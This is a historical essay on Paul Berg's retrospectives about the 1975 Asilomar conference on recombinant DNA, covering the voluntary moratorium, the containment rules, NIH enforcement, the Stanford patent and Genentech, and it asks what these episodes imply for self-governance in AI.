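# Paul Berg's retrospectives on Asilomar 1975 and what they imply for self-governance in AI

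## What did scientists agree to at Asilomar, and who enforced it?

Paul Berg (1926–2023) was an American biochemist at Stanford University who won a Nobel Prize in 1980. He did some of the first work on recombinant DNA, which scientists make in the laboratory by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 he led a group of biologists who asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments with it. This voluntary moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, and agreed to resume work under safety rules. "Asilomar" has since become shorthand for self-governance, in which the people who work in a field, rather than a legislature, write most of its rules.

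Berg repeatedly discussed the conference in essays and interviews. In 2008 he warned that publicly funded scientists must agree on rules with the public before corporate scientists come to dominate a field. Writers on AI governance have drawn on both the precedent and the warning. Whether either is useful to them depends first on what the scientists agreed to and who could enforce it.

### The experiment that Berg put off

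By 1971 Berg wanted to find out whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells, and he had chosen simian virus 40 (SV40) to test this. Researchers had isolated SV40 from monkeys in 1960, found that it caused tumours in hamsters, and then discovered it in batches of polio vaccine that several million people had received. The most detailed account of what followed is Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Donald Fredrickson took part in these events as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, when it issued its rules.

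Berg's group planned to join the DNA of SV40, a tumour virus, to bacterial genes for using the sugar galactose. Janet Mertz, a new graduate student, also wondered whether the viral DNA would multiply inside bacteria. The obvious choice was *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory species, which also lives in the human gut. In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. He thought bacteria carrying the virus's genes might escape and colonise people.

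Berg was annoyed, by his own account, and argued back. Then he asked around and found that most colleagues disliked the idea too. David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later recalled where their own talks ended up: the chance of harm was small, but they could not argue that it was zero. That autumn Berg told his group to postpone the step that would put the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. They still made the hybrid molecule itself, and published the work in 1972. (Accounts differ on how firm the plan had been. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had never meant to place the molecule in bacteria deliberately, whereas Fredrickson treats that as part of the proposal.)

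Pollack said he had been the one to complain because his own work did not need the technique. He suspected that if it had, he would have found a way not to worry. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, includes the remark. Katja Grace interviewed both Berg and Baltimore for the study.

### A moratorium with no penalty

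The worry spread beyond one laboratory when the technique became easy. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague showed that the enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA to leave "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut the same way. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used the enzyme to join two plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA), each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the result into *E. coli*. Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal research meeting in New Hampshire. The next morning the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, who chaired the meeting, sent the letter, and *Science* printed it in September. They wrote that nobody had established a hazard, but that prudence called for a committee to look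 into the possibility.

The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered six colleagues at MIT for a day in April 1974. Their letter came out in July with eleven signatures, including those of Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. The signatories asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first was making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The second was linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria, which included the step Berg had already postponed. The signatories also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

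This request had the Academy's backing and its signers' reputations behind it, but there was no penalty for ignoring it. Even so, according to Baltimore's lecture slides, *Asilomar* (2017), nobody ever learned of a violation outside the Soviet Union. Grace rightly counts this as evidence that informal social pressure can hold back research. It was not a very demanding test, though, because the pause lasted only about seven months and the committee had kept its list of experiments short, partly so that other scientists would accept it.

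### How the 1975 rule worked

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg had the final say on invitations, which went to about 90 Americans and 60 scientists from twelve other countries, nearly all molecular biologists, and to sixteen journalists who promised not to file stories until the meeting ended. Baltimore opened the meeting by excluding biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings, which limited the discussion to the danger of an accident.

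Nobody had good data on that danger. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist with experience of epidemics, asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemic disease, and they had to concede that they had too little experience. The way forward came largely from Sydney Brenner of Cambridge, who argued for biological containment. Besides keeping an organism behind filters and air locks, scientists could alter it genetically so that it would die if it escaped.

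The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set the rule that containment must be part of every experiment's design and that its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It described four levels of containment.

| Level | Intended for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Experiments with hazards that scientists can assess and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection |
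| Low | New kinds of organism that, on the available evidence, are not appreciably more harmful than the original | No pipetting by mouth; entry for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that throws up aerosols |
| Moderate | Experiments that might well yield an agent able to cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves; filters on vacuum lines; negative air pressure; weakened hosts and vectors |
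| High | Experiments whose products could do severe harm | Air locks; a shower at every exit; treatment of exhaust air and waste; rigorously tested hosts and vectors |

A vector is the plasmid or virus that carries foreign DNA into a cell, and the host is the cell that receives it. Three kinds of experiment went beyond the scale, and the organisers did not want anyone to do them yet: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

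Berg's postponed experiment shows how the scheme worked in practice. Putting SV40's DNA into *E. coli* fell under the heading for animal viruses. The 1974 letter had asked scientists not to do it at all, but from 1975 a laboratory could go ahead if it had moderate-risk facilities and used a host and vector that demonstrably grew poorly outside the laboratory. Biologists were still building such strains, so this meant more waiting. A researcher who purified a piece of the virus, and could show that the piece did not turn cells cancerous, could use existing vectors straight away in a moderate-risk laboratory, then move down to a low-risk one when safer hosts arrived.

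The organisers said that estimating risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They deliberately started strict, but they called their risk classes interim assignments and expected to revise them upward or downward.

### The lawyers and the vote

By Wednesday, the third day, the participants had spent most of their time on technical talks and on quarrels over whose experiments belonged in which class. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the moratorium lifted without the categorical restrictions that one working group had proposed. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. In an open letter written partly by molecular biologists, the activist group Science for the People argued that the profession could not regulate the work wisely alone. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

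That evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told the scientists that some regulation was necessary and that public bodies would insist on a say. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University went through negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation, and mentioned in passing that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their laboratories. Berg told Grace forty years later that some of the scientists "blanched". He believed the session changed the outcome, because afterward nobody felt able to go home without making a recommendation. Fredrickson likewise describes the audience closing ranks.

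The scientists feared both liability and legislation, and the fear of legislation gave them reasons both to act and to avoid strict recommendations. Brenner warned repeatedly that the government would step in if the scientists did nothing. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, thought that strict recommendations might become law. The organisers were open about wanting to keep government out, and Singer wrote in 1976 that they were all trying to head off any interest in legislation. Critics have since said that this motive drove the whole exercise, but that is probably too strong, since Berg had stopped his own experiment in 1971 without pressure from legislators.

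Berg's committee spent most of the night writing a statement and handed out copies on Thursday morning, with a noon deadline. The members had hoped to avoid a vote because, as one later explained, they expected to lose it. Brenner nevertheless asked for a show of hands on a short proposal to end the pause and let work proceed with appropriate safeguards, and support was overwhelming. As the lunch bell rang, Berg put the whole statement to the room as a provisional text, and one participant counted about four hands against.

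Watson, Lederberg and Cohen voted no. Two others, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky, remember doing the same, so the count may be off by one. Cohen protested at the time that he could not endorse a document without seeing its final wording, and later said that people who disagreed had been afraid to speak. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who leaned towards more caution, complained that the published report differed in several significant ways from the draft presented at the meeting. The vote is therefore good evidence that participants supported safeguards in principle, but weaker evidence that they agreed on the details.

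### NIH and its grants

The vote was not binding. It gained force the next day, when NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. In the summer of 1976, NIH issued full guidelines that still matched containment to risk but defined it more exactly, with four physical levels (P1 to P4) and three biological ones (EK1 to EK3, named after K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*). EK2 required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required confirming this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

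Scientists supplied the substance of the guidelines, but NIH enforced them. The guidelines were legally weak. They did not even have the status of a regulation, according to a 1985 legal analysis that Grace quotes. NIH could enforce them only through its contracts with the institutions it funded. Each institution signed a memorandum promising to comply, and NIH could withdraw funding from one that broke the promise. That was enough for universities, because NIH funded "the vast majority" of recombinant DNA projects, according to the National Library of Medicine.

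Companies that took no NIH money were free to ignore the guidelines. Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed them anyway, and Berg said much the same, but both had helped organise Asilomar and were speaking from memory four decades later.

Legislators took an interest, as the lawyers had predicted. Congress debated several bills and passed none. But in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted the research for three months, extended the ban to six, and set up a review board with a majority of non-scientists.

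### The hazards that did not appear

NIH did not substantially loosen the rules until the end of 1978, when biologists had more evidence. A 1977 meeting at Falmouth had concluded that K-12 turning into a dangerous gut pathogen was not a serious hazard. The revised guidelines came out in January 1979, and in *Interview with Dr. Maxine F. Singer* (Yanow, 1979), Singer said they now contained procedures for their own continual revision. In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught some of them. Baltimore thinks the guidelines were steadily relaxed because they were never law and because scientists judged them.

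The feared accidents never happened. In 2004, Berg wrote that he knew of no documented harm to public health from hundreds of millions of experiments. Baltimore now calls the original guidelines overly strict. Watson, who remembered losing a couple of years to them, came to regard the whole attempt as a mistake. Berg answered that the scientists had overestimated the risks, but that caution was sensible because they had no data to go on.

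Because the danger turned out to be small, nobody knows whether the containment would have held against a real one, and there is some reason to doubt it. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace that he and his colleagues later tested the supposedly crippled bacteria and found they could live on the spilled contents of ordinary *E. coli*, which are plentiful in sewers and the gut. The clean record also covers only accidents. After the Soviet Union fell, the world learned that its weapons scientists had used recombinant DNA techniques to engineer pathogens, a use that Baltimore had ruled off the agenda on the first morning.

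## Why did Berg think it worked, and why did he doubt it could be repeated?

In 1977, while the strict rules were still in force, Berg was unsure whether he would call for a moratorium again. He thought it had been right for that time and place, but if he had to do it over, he said, "I don't know what I would answer" (quoted in Distillations, a history of science magazine). He was much more confident in his later essays. He defended Asilomar in 1995, 2004 and 2008, but he made a different claim each time and warned about corporate scientists only in 2008.

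### Rules that change with the evidence

Berg wrote the first retrospective with Maxine Singer, who had also helped organise the conference. In *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), they argued that being forthright had helped scientists avoid restrictive legislation and get guidelines that loosened as knowledge accumulated.

They wanted regulators in other fields to copy this flexibility. They complained that governments sometimes control an environmental hazard only after it has done dramatic harm, and sometimes keep strict rules long after they know the risk is minimal. This advice does not depend on self-governance, since a government agency could follow it as well as a committee of biologists could.

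Berg and Singer were already worried that close ties between universities and companies might make it harder to maintain the "openness and trust" that basic research depends on. But they also thought the public would not benefit from the technology without companies, and that companies might not invest without patents. When leaders from 80 religious faiths opposed patents on human genes and genetically engineered animals, Berg and Singer treated the campaign as an obstacle to relieving suffering. They did not suggest that commercial interests would stop scientists from agreeing on safety rules.

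### Five conditions for success

Berg's essay for the Nobel Foundation, dated 26 August 2004, deals more directly with why the conference succeeded and whether anyone could repeat it. He gave five main reasons for its success.

One reason Berg gave for Asilomar's success was that scientists had raised the alarm about their own work. In a passage that Grace quotes, he said this had won the public's trust, because the people pointing out the risks had "every incentive to be left free" to carry on. That is broadly right, although the first complaint came from Pollack, who did not need the technique. Berg also wrote in 2008 that he was struck by how readily scientists saw risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. The field's self-criticism came mainly from scientists criticising each other's work. The public's trust did not last long. In an interview with Discover when he was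 78, Berg recalled that the public applauded at first, but began comparing the scientists to a fox guarding a chicken coop once the guidelines came out.

The problem was also sudden and technical. Baltimore told Grace that the new methods had taken him completely by surprise and that he knew of nobody who had predicted them. Once the problem appeared, biologists could do something about it in the laboratory. In a 2011 interview that Grace quotes, Berg said Brenner's idea of biological containment had changed many people's minds.

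Berg thought the presence of the press was very important. He told Grace that the journalists could ask questions in the formal sessions and join the informal ones in the evenings, which kept Asilomar from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists". He told her they made up more than ten percent of the participants. According to Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*, which paraphrases the 2008 essay, he put the share at about 15 percent. The lower figure is closer to the count in Cobb (2025), *Money and murder*.

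Not everyone was comfortable with the reporters' presence. The scientists agreed to switch off the official tape recorder when people wanted to speak freely, then voted on whether reporters had to switch theirs off too. Brenner remembered being the only person who voted yes. He put this down to Watergate, which had left the Americans afraid of seeming to cover something up. Letting reporters in also didn't guarantee calm coverage. The day after the conference, the *Boston Globe* reported on its front page that scientists would resume "risky work on genes" and raised the danger of an "Andromeda strain", a reference to Michael Crichton's novel about a lethal microbe. Berg and Singer still believed that informing the public had helped build support for a measured approach.

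Participants also made a sacrifice by putting off experiments in a competitive field. Some scientists had resented the burden of safety precautions even before the moratorium. At an earlier Asilomar meeting, on tumour viruses, Francis Black of Yale warned that precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer. He said that researchers who believed in that mission should accept some risk. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* includes his remarks.

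Critics doubt that the sacrifice was selfless. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) quotes a judgement that "self-interest, not altruism, was most evident at Asilomar", on the grounds that scientists who gave up nothing would have invited stringent outside regulation. The lawyers' session's effect on the audience gives this some support. But Berg's condition does not require pure motives, since a rule that requires sacrifice can earn trust even if people accept it partly to avoid a worse one. The criticism also suggests that success depended on a credible threat of legislation as well.

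The last condition was that the scientists reached agreement before opposition hardened. Organised opposition came later, when the activist Jeremy Rifkin called for a national referendum on the research and Science for the People sued NIH for issuing its guidelines without an environmental impact statement. By then the rules already existed, and NIH could keep applying them while the argument went on.

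Berg thought later disputes lacked these advantages. In a 2004 essay, he wrote that they were "beset with economic self-interest" and with ethical and religious conflict, and he expected a new Asilomar on them to fail. He did not single out economic interest as the decisive obstacle, and the essay does not mention AI. The astronomer Martin Rees had already written in 2003 that a voluntary consensus would now be far harder to reach, because the scientific community was much larger and commercial pressures had made competition more intense.

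### The narrow agenda

The problem at Asilomar was technical partly because the organisers had excluded commercial applications, weapons and human genetic engineering. Sheldon Krimsky made this narrowing central to his criticism in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), a social history of the controversy. He thought it meant the conference could supply only one of the things a policy needed. He also complained that the participants mostly assessed experiments they themselves wanted to do. He wrote that the organisers cared above all about keeping control of the issues, and that inviting a wider range of people would have risked losing it.

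The historian Susan Wright goes further in an email in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, calling the conference "an inherently political event" designed to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls. She says Berg and his colleagues had to exclude the most basic questions about military, industrial and medical uses. Baltimore's words lend this some support. According to GMWatch, a group critical of genetic engineering, he told an MIT audience in 1974 that the coming meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", and that scientists were stuck between their own interests and the public's.

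Berg always said the omission was deliberate. In 1995 he and Singer explained that there had been too little time and it was premature to discuss applications that were speculative and "certainly not imminent". In 2004 he wrote that the organisers had expected such matters to be dealt with as they became "imminent and estimable", whereas laboratories were already planning the experiments that might be hazardous. He told Discover that people had "legitimately criticized" the choice, but that with only three days the conference had to concentrate on safety. In 2015 he told Grace that weapons were also left out because the scientists felt they had no control over them and were not the right people to worry about them.

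Berg knew about the wider questions. He had dined with the bioethicist Leon Kass at Singer's invitation in 1970 and later corresponded with him about the social consequences of genetics. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, public debate at the start of the decade centred on the ethics of engineering human beings, and only later shifted to fears about escaping microbes. Shortly before the conference, Kenneth Quade, a man from Wisconsin, wrote to remind Berg that scientists and ethicists had urged the public to start discussing the moral and political implications.

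Berg's reply that those questions were distant holds up fairly well for human gene therapy, which researchers were still only attempting twenty years later, but less well for weapons. One of the conference's working groups wrote that military applications perhaps had the greatest potential for harm, and urged governments to ban them by treaty. After the meeting, Baltimore asked the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency whether the Biological Weapons Convention would cover such work. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) thinks the discussion of biological weapons would have been deeper had Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against them, attended.

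The reply is weakest for commercial use. Berg and Singer recalled that scientists in 1975 had expected important products soon. Eli Lilly, then a major producer of insulin, sent someone to the conference, and insulin made with recombinant DNA entered human trials in 1980. Grace's summary of Berg's 2004 list of distant matters includes biological warfare, misuse, genetic screening and therapy, and modified plants. It does not include companies' control of the technology, which Berg named in 2008 as the reason agreement would be impossible.

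Still, the organisers had a practical case for a short agenda. Attendees at a reunion 25 years after Asilomar concluded that the conference had succeeded only because the organisers had limited it to safety, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). The fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 had a much wider programme, with five themes and many working groups. No single issue dominated, according to Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, so the focused discussion that had emerged in 1975 was not possible. Berg's critics could accept all this and still object that the scientists had reached agreement by avoiding the questions on which the public most needed a say.

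### Why stem cells were different

Research on embryonic stem cells was Berg's main example of a dispute that a meeting like Asilomar could not settle. Scientists obtain these cells by destroying an early embryo. Berg told Discover that people kept asking him for another Asilomar, as if it were "a magic mechanism for resolving problems". But in 1975 everyone had been discussing how to do experiments safely. He said nobody could run such a meeting with participants who sincerely believed that a fertilised egg was a person and that harvesting its cells was murder.

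Berg told Grace that several conferences on stem cells had failed to reach consensus on anything because people talked past each other about when life begins. Safety measures could not have helped, since neither side based its case on the research being dangerous. Baltimore agreed that the Asilomar approach would be impossible for stem cells, because the questions rested on religious and social beliefs. But he thought a similar conference might help decide which research on influenza viruses was too dangerous to publish, since that question was close enough to science for scientists to discuss usefully.

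Berg opposed bills in Congress to ban cloning for stem-cell research, and was especially angry about a provision that would have denied Americans any treatment developed with the technique. An opponent might reasonably object to how he divided the matter into science, on which he was an expert, and faith, on which he thought discussion was hopeless. But his prediction did not depend on his side being right, because people who differ about whether an experiment is wrong in itself will not settle their disagreement by deciding how strictly to contain it.

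However, the example supports only part of his 2004 argument. It shows moral conflict preventing agreement but provides very little evidence about whether economic self-interest would do the same.

### The warning of 2008

In *Nature* in 2008, Berg asked whether a conference like Asilomar could help with controversies such as stem cells, gene therapy and genetically modified crops. Evilutionary Biologist's blog post *Asilomar '75* (2008) quotes the passage. The blogger saw no need for more regulation and predicted that ideological interests would hijack any such meeting, a concern similar to one Berg had in 2004.

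Berg's new lesson was for "all of science". When an emerging technology causes concern, he wrote, scientists from publicly funded institutions should find common cause with the wider public as early as possible on how to regulate it. Once corporate scientists begin to "dominate the research enterprise", he warned, "it will simply be too late".

In Quartz's paraphrase, Berg reasoned that most scientists working on recombinant DNA in the 1970s were in public institutions, so they could get together and voice their opinions. He also repeated his 2004 remark about economic self-interest almost word for word. In 2004, he had described self-interest as a feature of certain disputes, alongside religion and ethics. In Quartz, he was making a claim about who employs the scientists, and he attached a deadline to it. By that reasoning, a field could miss its chance even if its problem were purely technical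 and raised no religious dispute.

In his warning, Berg did not say how large a share of a field companies must account for before they dominate it, or whether to measure that share by researchers, money or important results. He also did not distinguish between two advantages of public funding, though a field could lose one without losing the other. University scientists can speak without consulting an employer's commercial interests, which helps them reach an agreement. Whoever funds research can also impose conditions on it, as NIH did, which helps to enforce an agreement. Baltimore told Grace that private funders such as the American Cancer Society agreed to follow NIH's rules too.

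Berg also advised scientists to work out regulation together with the public, which had almost no say at Asilomar in 1975. Krimsky records that non-scientists the biologists had consulted on ethics called for broad public input beforehand, and that their appeals were "heard in vain".

It is also unclear how much weight Berg ultimately gave to the commercial point. When he spoke to Grace in 2015, he again doubted that the model would work in many other situations. He told her that Asilomar had succeeded because the need for a solution was overriding and "ethical, religious or political concerns" had not got in the way. He said similar attempts on modified foods and stem cells had failed because those concerns pushed the science into the background. As Grace reports it, his explanation did not mention economic interests.

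## Were commercial interests really absent?

Berg's warning assumes that in the 1970s the scientists who understood recombinant DNA worked in public institutions and could set rules for it before companies had much at stake. He was largely right about who employed them. Public money also paid for the conference. Its programme, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), credits the National Cancer Institute (part of NIH) and the National Science Foundation. But several companies sent people to Asilomar, and by then Stanford had applied for a patent on work by two of the scientists who had signed the 1974 letter.

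### A patent during the moratorium

Merck, General Electric and Searle were there as well as Eli Lilly, according to Matthew Cobb, who has written a history of genetic engineering. He thinks the idea of making money "merely hovered in the air" at the meeting, as he put it in the Los Angeles Review of Books.

At Stanford the idea was more definite. The fullest account is *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, by the historian Doogab Yi (2025). In November 1969 Peter Lobban, a graduate student in Berg's department, proposed using joined DNA to make bacteria produce human hormones. By October 1973 John Morrow, one of Berg's students, and his collaborators Cohen and Boyer had put frog DNA into *E. coli*, and the bacteria had copied it into RNA. Berg learned of the experiment only after it was finished. The *New York Times* report on it, published on 20 May 1974, described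 bacteria growing large supplies of insulin.

Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read the article and approached the scientists. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work. Cohen also hesitated, until Reimers persuaded him that universities should not leave the profits from their research to private industry. Cohen submitted an invention disclosure, the first step towards a patent, on 24 June 1974. The letter asking for the moratorium came out on 26 July. Stanford filed the patent application in November, about four months into the moratorium and three months before the conference. The legal deadline for filing was about to expire.

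Morrow and Robert Helling, who had each written a paper with Cohen and Boyer, refused to sign statements that they were not co-inventors. Morrow wrote to Berg on 23 January 1975, and he also asked Cohen and Boyer how they could patent the methods when NIH had paid for most of the work. By 10 February Reimers was reporting on talks with Stanford's biochemists, who worried about how it would look to seek a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". In Berg's office, they discussed transferring the invention to an outside body, dropping the patent or going ahead. Stanford went ahead, and its lawyer said that neither Cohen nor Boyer would profit personally.

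Cobb writes that Berg was "horrified" to learn of the patent a few weeks before the conference. Cobb argues that if the news had come out, people would have seen self-regulation as "a way of getting rich quick". Berg feared that publicity would derail the talks on safety, according to Yi, and most participants seem not to have known. Helling asked Cohen about the application at Asilomar, but Cohen refused to discuss it.

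Berg later remembered this differently. In *A Stanford Professor's Career in Biochemistry, Science Politics, and the Biotechnology Industry* (2000), an oral history recorded in 1997, he said he first heard of commercial discussions when Boyer was forming Genentech, which went on to make insulin with recombinant DNA. But Genentech dates from April 1976, more than a year after Morrow's letter, which is a reason to check Berg's other recollections about money against the dates.

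The patent also complicates two of Berg's later arguments. He credited the scientists' openness with earning public trust, but some of that trust depended on the public not knowing about the patent. Cohen and Boyer also don't fit neatly into his 2008 contrast between publicly funded and corporate scientists, because they had both public grants and, through the patent, a possible commercial stake.

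There is little sign, though, that the patent influenced the rules, which did not suit the inventors. Cohen worked on plasmids that carry antibiotic resistance, and the conference included some plasmid experiments among those that nobody should do yet. Stanley Falkow, who sat on the plasmid working group, complained that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with microorganisms.

Restraint had a clearer effect on who got the credit. By mid-1972 Mertz had her EcoRI method and a suitable plasmid, and might have become the first person to clone a gene. She gave up the experiment because of the hazard and her unease about genetic engineering. Yi argues that the halt to work with tumour viruses gave Cohen and Boyer their opportunity, since they could use her joining method on DNA that did not come from viruses. The patent named Cohen and Boyer but not Mertz or Morrow. So a scientist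 who held back could lose a share in a valuable invention even before any of the people involved worked for a company.

### Genentech and the bills in Congress

The patent office accepted most of Stanford's claims on methods in an initial decision on 31 March 1975, five weeks after Asilomar began. Boyer had been thinking about making insulin since 1974, and the decision encouraged him to found Genentech with Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist.

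In a 2011 interview for iBiology, which publishes talks by biologists, Berg credited Genentech with ending the threat of federal legislation. Grace reproduces the exchange. Berg recalled that after the 1976 guidelines came out, critics called them too weak and Congress set out to prohibit the research. A senator from Arkansas, who admitted that he had never got through high-school chemistry, called it "the most dangerous work ever undertaken in this country". Berg said the founding of Genentech and its first stock issue "obliterated the concerns". After that, any prohibition looked like "shooting yourself in the foot". His interviewer, the biologist Larry Goldstein, asked whether the promise of insulin for children had won the argument. Berg replied that it had been one message, but the mood changed when people saw companies starting up.

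The dates support only part of this.

| Date | Rules and politics | Genentech |
|---|---|---|
| April 1976 | | Boyer and Swanson found the company |
| June 1976 | NIH issues its guidelines | |
| 1977 | The main bills come before Congress | In December the company announces that bacteria have made somatostatin, a human hormone |
| 1978 | The bills lapse without a vote into law; NIH starts to loosen its guidelines | In September its scientists make human insulin in bacteria, and Eli Lilly signs a contract |
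| October 1980 | | The company first sells shares to the public |

Genentech already existed when the main bills appeared, so its founding alone cannot have made Congress lose interest. Its share issue is also an unlikely cause, because it came about two years after those bills had died, and Berg himself said in his oral history that the debate over hazards had more or less disappeared by 1980. He also misremembered the bills as mainly a ban. The leading ones would have regulated the research, including in private laboratories.

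The announcements of somatostatin and insulin are better candidates because they came while Congress was still considering legislation and gave its members a product and an industry to lose. But biologists were also producing evidence then that the standard laboratory strain was safe, and many of them were lobbying. Berg spent a lot of time in Congress and travelled to city councils and universities, including San Diego and the University of Michigan, to head off local bans. Cohen campaigned against legislation while serving as a scientific adviser to Cetus, a biotechnology company in Berkeley, so the scientists' lobbying was not entirely separate from commerce. Berg believed that money was decisive. It probably helped to kill the bills, but the dates do not show that it was decisive.

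### Did companies follow the rules?

Before the guidelines came out, some critics noted at a public hearing that NIH's grants gave it no power over companies. In March 1977 protesters at a National Academy of Sciences forum carried a sign calling for "public debate before private profit".

Berg told Grace in 2015 that he had never worried about industry, and that companies followed the guidelines more closely than almost any academic centre did. Their plants and laboratories stood among people's homes, and he thought neighbours would have picketed a company and closed it down if they had learned it was avoiding the rules. In his view, it made more economic sense for companies to build the most secure facilities anyone could think of. Universities had less money and could afford only simple changes to their existing laboratories. Baltimore also mentioned the threat of bad publicity and companies'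 respect for their advisers' expertise.

Berg also said that industry lagged well behind the universities. For the first five or ten years, he said, most corporate laboratories had nobody who understood the technology. In 1980 his department set up a programme to teach companies about it. They paid for visits and early copies of papers but got no rights to discoveries. The companies caused part of the delay themselves. In the oral history, Berg recalled a Merck researcher who had thought of the same method of joining DNA that Berg's group used. The researcher's managers ordered him to stop after several months without success, and a few months later Berg gave a seminar there on how the method worked.

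This explanation fits large drug companies much better than start-ups, because Genentech had one of the technique's inventors from its first day. Genentech had no laboratory at first and spent $100,000 of venture capital on work in Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where commercial and academic research were hard to tell apart.

One of the best-known breaches of the rules happened at the same university. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF, was trying to clone the rat insulin gene. He used a plasmid that NIH had approved but not yet certified, apparently without understanding the difference. The laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the clones for another month before destroying them. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory in this period wrote that among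 the young scientists it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

The case partly supports Berg, because the people who broke the rules were publicly funded academics. But they were competing for a gene with obvious commercial value, and a UCSF colleague complained of "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab". Counting the case only as a university failure would leave out the role of commerce.

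Genentech complied by changing its method. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, the most secure kind. Boyer did not want to work in one, so in February 1977 he contacted Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, chemists at the City of Hope hospital in southern California who could build an artificial gene. NIH had written its guidelines mainly for unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA, so they did not cover artificial genes. Yi describes the choice as a way around the rules. It was also safer by the rules' own reasoning, since a gene built to a known sequence should not carry an unknown virus. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, who was also trying to clone insulin, had to use a P4 laboratory in Britain, where his team got only as far as rat genes. Yi thinks the race might have ended differently without Asilomar, so in this case a company benefited from complying with the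 rules.

Patent licences offered another way to bind companies. In June 1976, when scientists at an MIT symposium criticised the patent, Cohen said that Stanford would require industrial licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. In principle, this could have bound companies that grant conditions did not cover. But Reimers had already told NIH in 1974 that the main safeguard was responsible conduct by scientists, not patent rights, and Yi finds little evidence that the patent controlled how anyone used the technology.

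### Berg and DNAX

Berg had commercial interests of his own by the time he wrote his retrospectives, but in the 1970s he refused to consult for companies. By 1978 he had turned down at least four or five. He explained in the oral history that consulting would have damaged his credibility in the safety debate. He also thought that working for a company creates obligations that can easily colour a scientist's judgement of what is right or appropriate. Baltimore argued to him that the field was going to grow anyway, and that someone who took part would have a better chance of making it behave ethically. Berg found this reasonable but still refused most offers.

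Berg changed his mind in 1980, when he founded the biotechnology company DNAX with fellow biochemists Arthur Kornberg and Charles Yanofsky and the pharmaceutical entrepreneur Alejandro Zaffaroni. The company planned to use recombinant DNA in immunology, beginning with engineered antibodies. Berg had not objected to other scientists founding companies. He criticised Boyer because Genentech had done its work in a university's laboratories. He also argued against letting Stanford invest in its professors' companies, partly because the university might then favour those professors over others.

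Berg's involvement in DNAX does not make his 2008 warning hypocritical. By his own account, he stayed out of business while the rules were in dispute and entered it once the dispute had faded, which is roughly the order he later recommended. His reason for refusing consultancies also helps to explain the warning. If a paid connection can affect a scientist's judgement about safety, experts in a field where most of them have such connections will struggle to write rules that outsiders trust. However, Berg was describing his motives nearly twenty years later, when he was a company director.

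### Compliance is not agreement

Berg warned in 2008 that corporate dominance would make agreement impossible, then told Grace in 2015 that companies had behaved better than universities. The statements are compatible because the first is about agreeing on rules and the second is about following them. In the late 1970s companies were deciding whether to obey existing rules, which had been written without any need for their consent. Their good behaviour shows that a new industry can live with rules it inherits, especially when neighbours are watching, but it is little evidence of whether companies would have agreed on such rules among themselves.

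On this reading, commercial interests did little harm because they arrived late. NIH adopted the interim rules fourteen months before Genentech was founded, when few companies had any experiments to protect. But the timing was close. Stanford had already filed its patent application, and Genentech was two months old when the full guidelines appeared.

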